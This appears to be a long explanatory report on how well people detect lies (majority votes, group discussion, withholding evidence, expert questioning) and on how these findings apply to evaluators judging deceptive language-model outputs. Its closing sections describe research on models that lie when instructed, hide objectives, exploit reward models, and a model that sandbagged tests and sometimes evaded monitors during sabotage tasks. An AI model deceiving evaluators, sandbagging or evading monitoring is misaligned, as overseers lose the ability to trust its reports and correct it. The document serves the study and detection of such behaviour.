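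Verifiable detail may be a better cue to teach. In two online experiments by Verschuere and colleagues, ratings of verifiability correctly classified 69% to 70% of statements, slightly more than ratings of detail. A model can invent checkable details as easily as any others, so a reader would expose a made-up article by looking it up, not by rating the answer for such details.

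## Group discussion and majority votes

Training usually improves individual judges only slightly. An organisation could instead have several evaluators read each output and combine their opinions. The evaluators can vote separately and use the majority's label, or they can discuss the output and share their reasons before deciding.

### A majority vote of 101 judges

Voting can improve accuracy because people make different mistakes, which partly cancel out. Suppose 101 judges each have the same probability p of being right about a statement, and their mistakes are independent. The majority is right if at least 51 of them are right.

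P(majority right) = the sum, for k from 51 to 101, of C(101, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)¹⁰¹⁻ᵏ

C(101, k) is the number of ways to choose k judges out of 101. If every judge is right 54% of the time on every statement, the majority is right about 79% of the time.

But the 54% is an average of 61% accuracy on truths and 47% on lies. At those rates, the majority is right about 99% of truths and 27% of lies, or 63% overall. Voting amplifies the judges' existing bias. Slightly more than half of them believe the average lie, so larger panels accept more lies. A panel of 1,001 would catch 3% of lies, and its overall accuracy would fall to about 51%.

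Truth bias causes this problem, and changing the threshold for "lie" can fix it. On average, 47 of the 101 judges call a lie a lie, while 39 call a truth a lie. Both numbers are below 51, so a simple majority vote usually labels both lies and truths as true. If the panel instead called a statement a lie whenever at least 44 judges did, it would correctly identify about 79% of lies and 80% of truths. Removing the bias from each judge would work equally well, because each would then be right 54% of the time on both lies and truths, as in the original calculation.

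### When judges share the same mistakes

These calculations assume that judges make their mistakes independently, but a convincing liar fools most of them. In Law and colleagues' study, only 18% of the German speakers were right about the most misleading recording, so a majority vote of 101 such judges would almost certainly be wrong.

The earlier estimate that senders' apparent honesty has a standard deviation of about 13 percentage points gives a rough idea of the loss. Suppose the share of judges who believe a sender follows a normal curve with that standard deviation, averaging 61% for truths and 53% for lies.

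| | Truths right | Lies right | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judge | 61% | 47% | 54% |
| 101 judges, independent mistakes, 51 votes for "lie" | 99% | 27% | 63% |
| 101 judges, independent mistakes, 44 votes for "lie" | 80% | 79% | 79% |
| 101 judges, senders differ, 51 votes for "lie" | 79% | 41% | 60% |
| 101 judges, senders differ, 44 votes for "lie" | 62% | 61% | 61% |

Once senders differ in manner, lowering the threshold adds only about one point to overall accuracy. More judges would hardly help either, because they average out the judges' individual quirks but not the effect of the sender's manner. Even an unlimited panel with the best threshold would reach only about 62% accuracy.

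Real pooled judgments can do worse still. The averaged truthfulness ratings in Verschuere and colleagues' experiments were hardly better than guessing.

### Klein and Epley's experiments

Klein and Epley (2015), in *Group discussion improves lie detection*, tested whether people detect lies better by talking in a group than by taking a majority vote. In two of their four experiments, people watched ten videos of speakers making a statement and judged, alone or in a group of three, whether each speaker was lying, according to Quartz's *Research shows how you can tell if someone is lying*. Another experiment used clips from *Golden Balls*, a British game show in which contestants had to judge whether their rivals were lying, sometimes with up to £100,000 at stake.

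In the first experiment, Klein and Epley also simulated what would have happened if 15 of the people who worked alone had voted.

| | Overall | Truths | Lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals | 53.6% | 57.0% | 51.2% |
| Simulated votes of 15 people | 57.1% | 65.1% | 50.9% |
| Groups of three that talked | 61.7% | 60.6% | 63.9% |

Voting improved accuracy only on truths, as expected from judges who lean towards "true". If fifteen judges had these individual scores and made independent mistakes, their majority vote would have been right about 71% of truths and 54% of lies. The simulated votes fell short of both, which suggests that people made some of the same mistakes. Pacific Standard's *Lie Detection Takes a Village* reports a still smaller benefit from pooling, with accuracy of 54%.

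Discussion mainly helped people detect lies. Klein and Epley considered three explanations: that individual errors cancel out, that groups are less trusting, and that people share useful information. Voting helped only a little, which counts against the first explanation. Greater suspicion does not explain the result either. Groups caught 64% of the lies. If individuals had matched that rate just by becoming more suspicious, they would have called about 56% of the truths lies, but groups called only 39% of them lies. Groups' sensitivity (d′), which measures how well they told lies from truths, was about 0.63, compared with 0.21 for individuals.

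Klein and Epley conclude that the benefit comes from the discussion itself. One person might notice that a speaker avoided a question, while another might notice an odd detail. This explanation is reasonable, but ruling out the alternatives does not show what information the groups shared or how they used it.

The fourth experiment varied whether people began with a group discussion or with individual verdicts. Scientific American's *Lie Detection Is a Team Sport* reports that groups did better only when their members conferred before reaching a conclusion. In the same article, Epley cautions that the effects are small and variable. ScienceAlert describes a later, unpublished study by Klein in which discussion helped even when the group did not have to agree on a verdict.

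Klein suggests that organisations might do better to put untrained people in groups than to pay for training. The 8-point gain in the first experiment is about twice the average gain from training, but each verdict takes three people's time. With only ten videos, one or two unusual speakers could also strongly affect the result.

### Other studies of groups

Other researchers have had mixed results. *Structured Groups Make More Accurate Veracity Judgments Than Individuals*, by Hamlin, Bolger and colleagues, reviews two studies besides Klein and Epley's that found an advantage for groups. Frank and colleagues found in 2004 that groups were better than individuals at judging lies but not truths. McHaney and colleagues found in 2015 that established groups were better at judging both. However, Culhane and colleagues found no advantage for pairs, and Park and colleagues found none for groups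 of three to six. Park and colleagues used only two senders, so their result may reflect those two people more than groups' ability in general.

Hamlin and colleagues then tested an easier alternative to meetings. They asked 250 people to judge 16 written accounts of holidays, half of them invented, and to give a reason for each verdict. After each verdict, 200 of them saw the verdicts and reasons of 1, 5, 9 or 13 earlier readers and could then change their own. The other 50 saw a short summary of the account instead.

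Accuracy rose by 1.0 point for people who saw one other opinion, and by 2.8, 3.1 and 4.3 points for those who saw 5, 9 and 13. Most of the improvement was on lies, as in Klein and Epley's first experiment. The differences between group sizes were not statistically significant. Accuracy fell by 2.8 points among people who saw only a summary, but the difference between them and the people who saw one opinion was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.051). The larger groups had no control group with a similar amount to read, so some of their gain may have come from spending longer on each account.

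The choice of accounts also favoured groups. Hamlin and colleagues selected accounts that about 60% of readers in an earlier test had judged correctly, which excluded any that fooled most people. They reply that following the majority should help whenever judges are more accurate than chance. But this is true only if judges beat chance on lies and truths separately, which the average laboratory judge does not.

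However, the participants do not seem to have simply followed the majority, because the share of opinions that contradicted their own did not predict whether they changed their minds. They may have paid more attention to the reasons, but they also made poor use of the verdicts. The people who saw 13 opinions were right 68% of the time in the end. About 70% of the verdicts they saw were correct, so always following the majority would have made them right more than 90% of the time if the readers' mistakes were independent.

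Discussion also helps people recognise fake news. In *Thinking together*, participants judged news stories more accurately after a brief group discussion than before it, or after extra time to think alone. How well they knew each other, how much they feared others' judgment and how much they enjoyed the discussion did not predict the improvement. But someone in the group may know facts relevant to a news story, which is less likely with a lie about a holiday. Voting also works better when most people can recognise a false story. If three people are each right 75% of the time and make independent mistakes, the majority will be right 84% of the time.

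How much discussion helps with a task may depend largely on whether group members can prove their points. *The potential for effective reasoning guides children’s preference for small group discussion* discusses research on problem-solving in which one person can correct a mistaken majority. This happens when the group has a shared way of showing that an answer is right or wrong, and the strength of the argument matters more than the person's confidence. A group should gain less from discussion if its members have only impressions to share, such as that a speaker seems evasive, because these don't prove anything.

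### Panels that label AI outputs

Suppose five evaluators, each as accurate as the average laboratory judge, separately read the same 1,000 outputs, 20 of which are deceptive. The table shows the results of different rules for flagging an output, assuming the evaluators' mistakes are independent.

| "Lie" votes needed, out of 5 | Deceptive outputs caught, out of 20 | Honest outputs flagged, out of 980 |
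|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19 | 897 |
| 2 | 15 | 633 |
| 3 | 9 | 294 |
| 4 | 3 | 78 |
| 5 | 0 or 1 | 9 |

A majority vote of the five evaluators catches 9 deceptive outputs, the same number as a single evaluator. It wrongly flags 294 honest outputs, compared with the single evaluator's 382, but takes five times as much reading. Requiring fewer votes to flag an output catches more deception but also flags most of the honest outputs.

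A majority vote can correct occasional mistakes, such as when one evaluator misreads an answer or is unusually strict, but it can't correct a mistake that most evaluators make, and can even make it more common. In the earlier example of a model whose style made it seem more honest, a single evaluator caught 7 of the 20 deceptive outputs. A majority of five such evaluators would catch only about 4. The final labels would look more consistent, so a developer might trust them more.

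Agreement between evaluators is weak evidence for the same reason. Even if their mistakes were independent, an output that all five called deceptive would have only about a 5% chance of being deceptive, compared with 2% for an output picked at random from the set. An output that all five approved would still have a 1% chance.

Disagreement can be more useful if the organisation finds out why it occurred. Sometimes evaluators disagree only because some of them say "lie" more readily than others. In other cases, one evaluator knows the subject or has checked something. If four evaluators approve an answer because it reads well, and the fifth has searched for the cited article and found that it does not exist, a majority vote discards the only good evidence. In a discussion, the fifth could show the others the search results. If the organisation records only the majority label, it also has no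 record of the objection.

A sensible procedure would be for evaluators to record their verdicts and reasons independently, then discuss the outputs they disagree on. This would preserve objections that might disappear if the first speaker influenced everyone else. The organisation would still need to check some of the unanimously approved outputs against ground truth, because the panel would never discuss deceptions that fooled all its members.

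This advice relies on experiments with human senders. No published experiment seems to compare voting with discussion when groups judge deceptive text from a language model. Social deduction games such as Mafia, where players talk and then vote on who is lying, come fairly close. *Lying in Groups*, an experiment registered by a researcher at the University of Utah, is designed to test majority votes about written lies. It varies whether group members have the same financial incentives, which could matter if an organisation pays evaluators for speed or for agreeing with each other. The registry lists the experiment as in development, with an end date of December 2026.

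## Using evidence and questions instead of cues

Judges in the usual lie-detection experiment cannot look anything up or question the sender. When researchers allow either, accuracy often rises well above 54%. Some of these methods would work on a language model with little change, but others depend on how human liars think.

### How people discover lies in everyday life

In a 2002 study, Park, Levine and colleagues asked college students to recall a lie they had discovered, and found that most had discovered it through outside information. Their sources included physical evidence, other people, confessions, and contradictions with something they already knew. *How People [Try to] Detect Lies in Everyday Life* (Sánchez, Masip and Herrero, 2021) cites a combined analysis of four such studies, in which sources like these provided 82% of the clues people reported and the liar's behaviour provided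 17%.

People may remember the proof of an old lie and forget what first made them doubt it. Sánchez and colleagues therefore asked 25 students to fill in a survey each time they thought they had discovered a lie during a ten-week period. The students reported 67 lies. They had not suspected 41 of these until one or more clues revealed the lie, and 48 of those 58 clues had nothing to do with behaviour. The students discovered only 43% of the 67 lies within ten minutes.

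The students suspected the other 26 lies first and then investigated. About a third of what they tried involved watching the person or provoking a reaction. But when they named the most useful thing they had done, 14 of the 19 answers involved outside information and four involved behaviour. Some researchers think behaviour still matters because it makes people suspicious. *How People Really Suspect Lies* (Masip and Sánchez, 2019) re-examined the data behind that claim. Behaviour played a bigger part in suspicion than in discovery, but other information still tended to prompt suspicion more often.

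All these studies leave out the lies that nobody discovered, so they show how known lies came to light but not whether evidence exposes most lies. Sánchez and colleagues also had to take the students' word that the 67 statements were lies.

### Background facts and motives

In eight experiments published in 2010, Blair, Levine and Shaw tested whether background facts help people detect lies. Judges given only the sender's behaviour were right 57% of the time, while those who also knew relevant facts about the situation were right 75% of the time. If judges were equally accurate on lies and truths, the facts raised their d′ from about 0.35 to 1.35. Training in cues has never produced an average gain that large.

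A judge can compare a claim with known facts, or use knowledge of the situation to decide whether the claim is plausible. Social Science Space's *Putting the Detective Work in Lie Detection* (2015) describes a 2001 study in which students reached 69% accuracy when the interviews were about issues on their own campus.

In *Content, context, cues, and demeanor in deception detection*, Levine (2022) distinguishes this use of facts from the use of cues. The number of details in a statement is a cue, and a judge can count details without understanding them. To check whether the details fit with other known facts, the judge has to understand what they mean. For example, a reader who knows that a journal first appeared in 1998 will notice if a made-up article is cited as appearing in it in 1985.

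Knowing the sender's motive can be even more useful. In a 2013 experiment by Bond and colleagues, which Sánchez and colleagues describe, judges who only watched the senders were right 51% of the time. Judges who also knew whether each sender had an incentive to lie were right 76% of the time, and those who knew the incentives but didn't see the senders were right 97% of the time. Watching the senders evidently made judges rely less on the incentives, even though the incentives alone were almost always enough to judge correctly.

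Accuracy of 97% is possible only if almost all the senders did what their incentives favoured. Motives are less informative elsewhere, because many honest people would also benefit from lying. For example, every job applicant, honest or not, has a reason to exaggerate.

Background information can also make judges too suspicious. O'Connor, Lyon and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond 50%*, gave adults an interview with a child and information about the event and how someone might have coached the child to lie. The information improved accuracy, but specific details about the coaching made the adults call too many reports lies. In a second study with 100 participants, a simpler description of the coaching removed this bias but slightly reduced accuracy. Evaluators who are told exactly how a model has misled people before might also become too suspicious.

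When people get information may matter too. Targow (2020), in *Appellant's Second Supplemental Brief*, used Levine's work in a murder appeal in California. The trial judge had made the defence wait until after the prosecution's case to give its opening statement. Targow argued that, as a result, when a key witness denied knowing the perpetrators, the jurors were unaware that the defence had evidence to contradict her. This is a lawyer's argument, and nobody tested it on jurors. Levine advises people to keep revising a judgment as new information arrives.

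### Withholding evidence and disclosing it later

Levine recommends investigating before an interview, so that the interviewer knows what to ask and can recognise a false answer. Strategic Use of Evidence, a method that Maria Hartwig, Pär Anders Granhag and colleagues developed for police interviews, depends on this preparation. Suppose a wallet has disappeared from a bag in a bookshop and the police have found a customer's fingerprints on the bag. The interviewer would take these steps.

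1. Before the interview, think of innocent explanations for the evidence. The customer may have moved the bag to reach a book.
2. Ask the customer to describe the visit to the shop, without mentioning the fingerprints.
3. Ask questions that cover the innocent explanations, such as whether the customer saw or touched a bag, still without revealing why.
4. Disclose the fingerprints and ask the customer to explain them.

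A guilty customer doesn't know what the police have found and will probably avoid mentioning the bag or deny touching it. An innocent customer has less reason to hide moving it. If the interviewer mentioned the fingerprints first, the guilty customer could claim to have moved the bag because it was in the way, and the two accounts would sound the same.

Hartwig and colleagues tested the method in 2006 with 82 police trainees, each of whom interviewed one mock suspect. Trainees who had learned the method were right 85% of the time, compared with 56% for the others. Each group had only 41 interviews, so the 95% confidence interval for the trained group is about 72% to 93%. The trainees also had relevant evidence in every case, and the method can't help an interviewer who has none. It can also incriminate an honest person who has forgotten touching the bag.

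### Unanticipated questions and separate interviews

Liars often prepare, but they can prepare only for the questions they expect. In a 2009 experiment by Vrij and colleagues, some pairs had eaten lunch together in a restaurant, while others had only agreed to say they had. The interviewer questioned each person alone. After some predictable questions about the lunch, the interviewer asked about the order of events and where things were in the restaurant, and had each person draw its layout.

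The researchers then compared the two partners' answers. Honest partners could rely on memories of the same room, while lying partners had to invent a layout separately. Honest and lying pairs differed only on the unanticipated questions, because the liars had agreed on answers to the others. By measuring agreement between partners, the researchers correctly classified up to 80% of the pairs, with the drawings giving the best results. A new study would probably find a lower rate, because that figure comes from the most successful measure. Honest partners could also disagree because they remember things differently, and lying partners could agree by describing a restaurant they both knew.

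### Making lying more mentally demanding

A third approach relies on the extra mental effort it takes to make up and remember a story. If the interviewer adds another demanding task, such as telling the story in reverse order, a liar should have less capacity left and show clearer signs of difficulty.

In 2017, Vrij, Fisher and Blank combined 14 studies of this and related methods, including asking unexpected questions and encouraging people to say more.

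| | Truths right | Lies right | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard interviews | 57% | 47% | 56% |
| Mentally demanding interviews | 67% | 67% | 71% |

The overall figures are not simple averages of the other two columns, which suggests that some studies reported only overall accuracy. The advantage is 15 points whether we use the overall figures or those averages. Greater suspicion cannot explain the advantage, because accuracy rose on truths as well as lies. The separate figures for truths and lies imply that d′ rose from about 0.10 to 0.88.

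Levine, Blair and Carpenter disputed the estimate in 2018, arguing that odd results in the standard interviews and unreliable data had inflated the difference. Vrij and colleagues replied that a reanalysis supported their main results. The objection has some force because the standard interviews in the table produced a lower d′ than judges usually achieve by watching a video. The method would still have an advantage over the usual 54%, but part of the increase in d′ is due to the unusually low d′ in the standard interviews.

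Loconte and colleagues quote the 71% figure without discussing the dispute. They note that several unrelated ways of analysing a sender's words reach 70% to 75% accuracy, and suggest that this may be a ceiling. The 85% accuracy that interviewers reached by withholding evidence doesn't contradict them, because those interviewers compared the suspect's words with evidence from outside the statement.

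### Expert questioners

Skilled interviewers who question people directly achieve the highest accuracy in this research. In *Expertise in Deception Detection Involves Actively Prompting Diagnostic Information* (Levine, Clare and colleagues, 2014), students took a difficult quiz with cash prizes and had a chance to cheat. According to *Decades of lie detection research has been unrealistic* (Jarrett, 2014), each student had a partner who secretly worked for the researchers, and the experimenter left them alone for a while with the answer sheet in the room.

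An expert who trained police and military interrogators questioned 33 students for about four minutes each. He asked how they had known the answers they got right, how someone might have cheated, and what they thought their partner would say in the next interview. He also told them that cheating for the money was less serious than trying to sabotage the study, which made it easier to confess. All four cheaters confessed, no innocent student did, and the expert classified everyone correctly. Because so few had cheated, someone who believed all 33 students would have been right 88% of the time.

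The second experiment is a better test. Five federal agents conducted 89 interviews, and cheating had occurred in 40 of them. The agents correctly judged whether there had been cheating 97.8% of the time. They obtained admissions in 34 of the 40 cheating cases, again with no false confessions. When 34 students watched a sample of the recordings, they were right 93.6% of the time.

Those students needed very little skill, because anyone who accepted every admission and believed everyone else would have been right in 83 of the 89 cases (93%). The agents made only two mistakes, so they must have recognised at least four of the six cheaters who didn't admit it. But their main achievement was getting people to admit what they had done. The cheaters would have had more reason to keep quiet if they had faced a long prison sentence.

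Ordinary questioning does much less. Levine describes a "probing effect", in which observers are more likely to believe someone who has answered questions but are no more accurate. Some questions make judgments worse. In Levine (2023), *Deception detection and question effects*, 81 South Korean students watched interviews with Americans, and their accuracy ranged from about 30% to 65% depending on the type of question. An evaluator who asks a chatbot "Are you sure?" and gets a confident answer might trust it more without good reason.

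### Which methods carry over to a language model

The table applies some of these results to 1,000 outputs, 20 of which are deceptive. Every row except the first assumes that accuracy is the same for lies and truths.

| What the judge has | Accuracy with human senders | Deceptive outputs caught, out of 20 | Honest outputs flagged, out of 980 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the statement and the sender's manner | 54% | 9 | 382 |
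| A mentally demanding interview | 71% | 14 | 284 |
| Background facts | 75% | 15 | 245 |
| Evidence, disclosed late | 85% | 17 | 147 |
| Knowledge of a decisive motive | 97% | 19 | 29 |

Even at 85% accuracy, only about one flagged output in ten would be deceptive. An organisation would still need a way to check each flagged output, but it would have far fewer honest outputs to investigate.

Withholding evidence also applies directly to questioning AI models. Suppose a coding model reports that its program passed every test, but the evaluator has a log showing that two tests never ran. If the evaluator shows the model the log first, the model can write an explanation that fits it. The evaluator should first ask which tests the model ran and what each one showed, then ask about the two missing tests, and only then show the log. A false account is stronger evidence of deception if the conversation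 still contains the record of the model's actions, because the model then had the correct information available, though it could still be a careless mistake.

Unlike a police officer, an evaluator can also restart the conversation from the same point, and the model will have no memory of the first interview unless the developer has given it one. The evaluator can disclose the log early in one run and late in another, and repeat each version many times to see whether the model's answers differ consistently.

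Unanticipated questions are less promising. A person who prepares a false alibi has ready answers to only some questions, but a model can answer almost any question fluently, perhaps without having prepared any answers. The questions could still reveal an invention if the evaluator compares answers across separate conversations. A model that has made up a study may say the study had 80 participants in one conversation and 300 in another.

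Fresh copies of a model are like suspects whom the police have kept apart, except that the copies share the same training. Suppose copies agree on a detail 90% of the time when the model learned it in training, and 10% of the time when the model makes it up. Agreement between two copies is nine times as likely for a learned detail as for an invented one. But copies will also agree 90% of the time on a false detail that the model learned, so agreement can't show whether a learned detail is true. The same applies if training has taught the model to give a particular misleading answer. Comparing models from different developers would help somewhat, although they may have learned the same error from the same websites.

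Mental load may have no counterpart in language models. A model doesn't get nervous or tired, and telling a story backwards is just another task for it. A very demanding task can make its answers worse, but it might worsen honest answers as much as deceptive ones. The closest equivalent is perhaps to limit how much a model can write before it answers, since some models work through a problem in text first. Researchers would have to show that this limit affects deceptive answers more than honest ones.

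### Attempts to question models

Pacchiardi and colleagues made an early attempt in *How to Catch an AI Liar* (2023). After a suspected lie, a program asked the model a fixed list of unrelated yes-or-no questions, and a simple statistical classifier used the answers to predict whether the model had lied. The researchers trained the classifier on GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model they had instructed to lie about facts. The classifier also worked on other models and other kinds of lies, including some in a simulated sale.

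This method needs no evidence about the disputed statement, but it relies on cues. Like the equations psychologists fitted to human speakers, it could fail when the sender or the situation changes. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) cites it as early work and concludes that nobody has yet achieved general and robust lie detection for language models. Most of the paper's tests concern detectors that read a model's internal states.

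In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to exploit errors in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. Four teams of human investigators, who did not know this, then tried to find out what was wrong with the model. Three succeeded, using a combination of conversations with the model, searches of its training data and tools for examining its internals. The fourth team could only exchange messages with the model, and failed. This fits Levine's advice to investigate before interviewing, but the study had only one model and four teams, so it is hard to separate the effect of access from differences between the teams.

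In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained language models to use a piece of knowledge while denying that they had it. One model, for example, wrote replies that suited a female user but denied knowing the user's gender. Another language model, acting as the investigator, then tried to guess the secret using various techniques. In two of the three settings, the most successful technique was to write the beginning of the trained model's reply and let it continue, which no interviewer can do with a human suspect.

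The researchers in both projects had planted the secret, so they could tell when an investigator was right. A developer who audits an ordinary model doesn't know whether there is anything to find. A search that finds nothing may mean that the model is honest or that the questions were poor.

Asking a model to report its own misconduct is closer to what Levine's experts did. In *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (2025), Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI had GPT-5 Thinking write a confession after its main answer, in response to a standard request rather than questions from a person. During training, confessions were rewarded only for honesty, and admitting a fault did not reduce the reward for the answer. The model often admitted faults it had concealed in its main answer, and training made its confessions modestly more honest.

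None of Levine's students confessed falsely, but models may, because they sometimes accept a user's accusation even when they were right. Suppose 20 of the 1,000 outputs are deceptive, and a model confesses to 80% of those and 10% of the honest ones. It would confess to 16 deceptive outputs and 98 honest ones, so only 14% of its confessions would be correct. An organisation that relies on confessions therefore also has to request them for outputs it knows to be honest, to measure how often the model confesses falsely.

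A simpler approach is to change the model's instructions and ask again. Von Klinski and colleagues told three models to play characters such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician, and had a program ask them factual questions. The program asked the same questions under the instruction "You are a helpful assistant." The researchers treated the answer a model gave consistently under this neutral instruction as its belief, so a contradictory answer in character counted as a lie even though the model was only playing a part.

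Their final collection contains 8,916 answers. Half are false answers that a model gave in character, and half are correct answers that it gave under the neutral instruction. This shows that a model can state a falsehood firmly in one conversation and correct it in another. It doesn't show how often a neutral instruction produces a correct answer, because the researchers kept only questions on which all three models behaved this way. An evaluator could make the same comparison when a developer's instructions, such as an order to promote a product, might have caused a misleading answer. But if training itself had taught the model to mislead, the neutral answer could be just as false.

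## Whether findings about human liars apply to language models

Almost all of the evidence so far comes from people lying to other people. One argument for applying it to evaluators of AI outputs is as follows.

1. People who judge a human sender's statement by its wording or the sender's manner do little better than chance.
2. The main cause is that lies leave only weak traces in wording and manner.
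3. A language model's lies leave traces that are as weak or weaker.
4. Someone who judges a model's output has nothing better to go on than those traces.
5. Evaluators will therefore miss much of a model's deceptive output.

The 2006 meta-analysis supports the first premise, and the lens-model results support the second. The third and fourth are about language models, and the conclusion depends on both. Evaluators could learn to spot a model's lies if the lies left obvious traces, and weak traces would hardly matter if evaluators had good evidence from other sources.

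### Causes of cues that a model could share

Psychologists have proposed four reasons why lying might show. A liar may be nervous, feel guilty, have to think harder, or try too hard to control the impression they make.

Nervousness depends on a body. *Leveraging natural language processing, machine learning, and a knowledge-grounded language model* describes lying as a social threat that raises the stress hormone cortisol, which impairs the parts of the brain that plan speech. A model has no hormones, but it can write like a nervous person because its training text includes nervous characters. It can do this as easily when its statement is true as when it is false.

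Nobody knows whether a model can feel guilt, but training might have a similar effect. Developers train models to be honest, so an instruction to lie conflicts with that training, which may affect what the model writes. *Reasoning-Token Spikes Under Prompted Untruthful Responses in Large Language Models* (Morales, Dominik and colleagues, 2026) reports some signs of this. When told to play a liar, the model Qwen sometimes wrote in its reasoning that the instruction might be a test of its safety guidelines.

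Morales and colleagues were mainly interested in mental effort. Many recent models write out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. The researchers counted the tokens (short chunks of text) in these steps as three models answered 210 multiple-choice questions. They told each model to play someone who always tells the truth, someone who always says what is false, or someone who doesn't care whether what they say is true. The table compares the average length of the reasoning in each role with its length for truthful answers.

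| Model | Told to lie | Told to disregard the truth |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-e4b | 1.1 times as long | 1.1 times as long |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 2.0 times as long | 2.1 times as long |
| Qwen-3.5-9b | 3.1 times as long | 4.0 times as long |

The figures for Gemma cover only responses that included reasoning. Gemma left out the reasoning in 28% of responses when told to be truthful and in 6% when told to lie.

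Mental effort may therefore have a counterpart in models, but the experiment doesn't show that lying itself causes the extra reasoning. The researchers had expected indifference to need the least reasoning, because it doesn't require a model to find the true answer first. Indifference needed about as much as lying in two models and more in the third. The models used some of the extra text to work out what the strange role required, which a model that misled users without being told to wouldn't need to do. The models also answered with a single letter, so the answer itself couldn't show how much effort they had made. A user might notice a longer wait, but would have to know how long the model usually takes on that question.

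Liars' attempts to control their behavior give them away because they cannot fully manage their face and voice while choosing their words. A chatbot answers only in words, so control should make its lies more convincing. In one trial, Qwen's reasoning included the point that the most plausible wrong answer would make the better lie.

Of the four causes, only effort has a measured counterpart in models, and that counterpart appears before the answer. This supports the third premise, but a model's lies could still have unusual features that no theory about people would predict.

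### False text by models and by people

The early study *Linguistic Markers of AI-Generated Text Versus Human-Generated Text* (Markowitz, Hancock and Bailenson, 2023) compared hotel reviews written by ChatGPT with honest and dishonest reviews written by people. ChatGPT's reviews were more analytical and more emotional. *I Slept Like a Baby* (Giorgi, Markowitz and colleagues, 2023) then used 400 reviews of each kind to estimate 13 traits of the apparent author, such as age, personality and empathy. People's honest and dishonest reviews differed significantly only in empathy, while ChatGPT's reviews differed from both and varied less. A classifier using only these traits separated truthful from deceptive reviews with an AUC of up to 0.966, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

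That is weaker evidence against the third premise than it looks. ChatGPT has never stayed in a hotel, so all of its reviews were false, and a classifier could do well just by recognising ChatGPT's style. *Text Analysis in Adversarial Settings* (2019) had already warned that detecting machine-written reviews is a different task from detecting fake reviews by people, because the deception in machine-written reviews is about who wrote them. An evaluator already knows that a model wrote the output, so the useful comparison is between true and false text by the same model.

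Rodrigues, Sturm and Pinheiro (2026), in *A linguistic comparison between human- and AI-generated content*, made that comparison with Portuguese news. They collected true and false stories written by people, and had GPT-4o, Mistral Large and Llama 3.3 write both kinds. People wrote false news more casually and angrily than true news, but the models' writing was formal and upbeat in both. In false stories, the models used 54% to 64% fewer informal words than people did, and 33% to 51% fewer words expressing anger. An automatic misinformation detector was 93% accurate on the human texts and 75% on the models'. This fits the third premise, although 75% is still far better than guessing.

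Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models*, come closer to explaining the difference. They trained a classifier that distinguished true personal stories from invented ones with 78% accuracy. People and Llama 3.3 then rewrote stories to fool the classifier without changing their meaning. They had up to ten attempts and received the classifier's result after each one.

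| Successful rewrites | People | Llama 3.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Lies that came to look true | 52.7% | 90.6% |
| Truths that came to look like lies | 52.2% | 4.2% |

When people wanted a lie to look true, they added sensory detail and removed words about thinking, and they did the reverse when they wanted a truth to look false. Llama's rewrites moved towards the wording of true stories in both cases. Even when the researchers asked it only to paraphrase, without mentioning lying, 35.4% of the lies passed as true after one rewrite, compared with 53.8% when they asked it to fool the classifier. Llama's ordinary style seems to remove some of the traces that human liars leave.

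Part of this effect could be statistical. The researchers used only stories that the classifier had judged correctly with at least 80% confidence, and extreme scores tend to drop after any change. They also tested only one classifier, and people wrote the original lies. Still, a model that writes its own lies presumably already uses the style that made these lies look true.

Readers have also found models' falsehoods slightly harder to spot than people's. In an experiment by Spitale and colleagues, described in *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*, 697 participants scored 0.92 at recognising false tweets by people and 0.89 at recognising those by GPT-3, a model from 2020. Both scores are far above the usual result in lie detection. In *Interrupting the Chain* (2026), readers correctly judged 75.1% of AI-written fake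 news and 65.8% of AI-written true news. That gives a d′ of about 1.1, compared with about 0.2 for laboratory judges.

The third premise therefore holds fairly well for the traces that psychologists look for. But weak traces lead to poor detection only when judges have nothing else to use, and these readers could compare a story with what they already knew about the world, which people judging a stranger's holiday story cannot do.

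### What a judge of a model has

The fourth premise is the weakest part of the argument because evaluators often have evidence besides the output itself. Someone checking a model's summary of a contract, for example, may have the contract. Comparing the two takes time, but the result doesn't depend on how honest the summary sounds.

An evaluator can also run the same request again. In *Think Before You Lie*, Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2026) gave models dilemmas in which honesty had a downside, such as whether to accept praise for a colleague's work. When the researchers reworded a dilemma or sampled a new answer, recommendations to deceive changed much more often than recommendations to be honest. An unstable answer could be a reason to look more closely. But the experiment measured what the models recommended, and nobody has shown that their own deceptions are equally unstable.

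A model's visible reasoning can reveal much more than its answer. In one of Morales and colleagues' trials, GPT-OSS wrote in its reasoning that D was the correct option and that a liar must avoid it, then chose A. Anyone who read that reasoning would know the answer was deliberately false.

A model's reasoning is less helpful for detecting deception when it doesn't state the decision. Yuan and colleagues cut off a model's reasoning just before it revealed the recommendation and asked another model, Gemini 3 Flash, to predict the outcome. Gemini predicted correctly for about 97% of the reasoning that led to honesty but only 53% of the reasoning that led to deception. Together, these figures show good discrimination, since a hit rate of 0.53 and a false-alarm rate of 0.03 give a d′ of about 2.0, although the researchers describe the 53% as no better than chance. At those rates, a judge given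 1,000 outputs, 20 of them deceptive, would catch about 11 deceptions and wrongly flag about 29 honest outputs. The average human judge in laboratory studies would catch 9 and wrongly flag 382.

This advantage may not last. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, the company's most capable released model, Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information there. When OpenAI told it to evade monitoring, Astra could deliberately do badly on tests without being caught and sometimes got past the monitors during sabotage tasks.

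OpenAI adds that most of this evidence comes from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, and that overall, Astra broke safety and security restrictions less often than its predecessor. OpenAI also found no sign of hidden messages in the reasoning. The results still weaken visible reasoning as evidence, because a judge most needs it when a model is trying to hide something. Fortune (2026) reports that several safety experts fear other companies will copy Astra's design, a looped Transformer, and take it further, until people can no longer read a model's reasoning at all.

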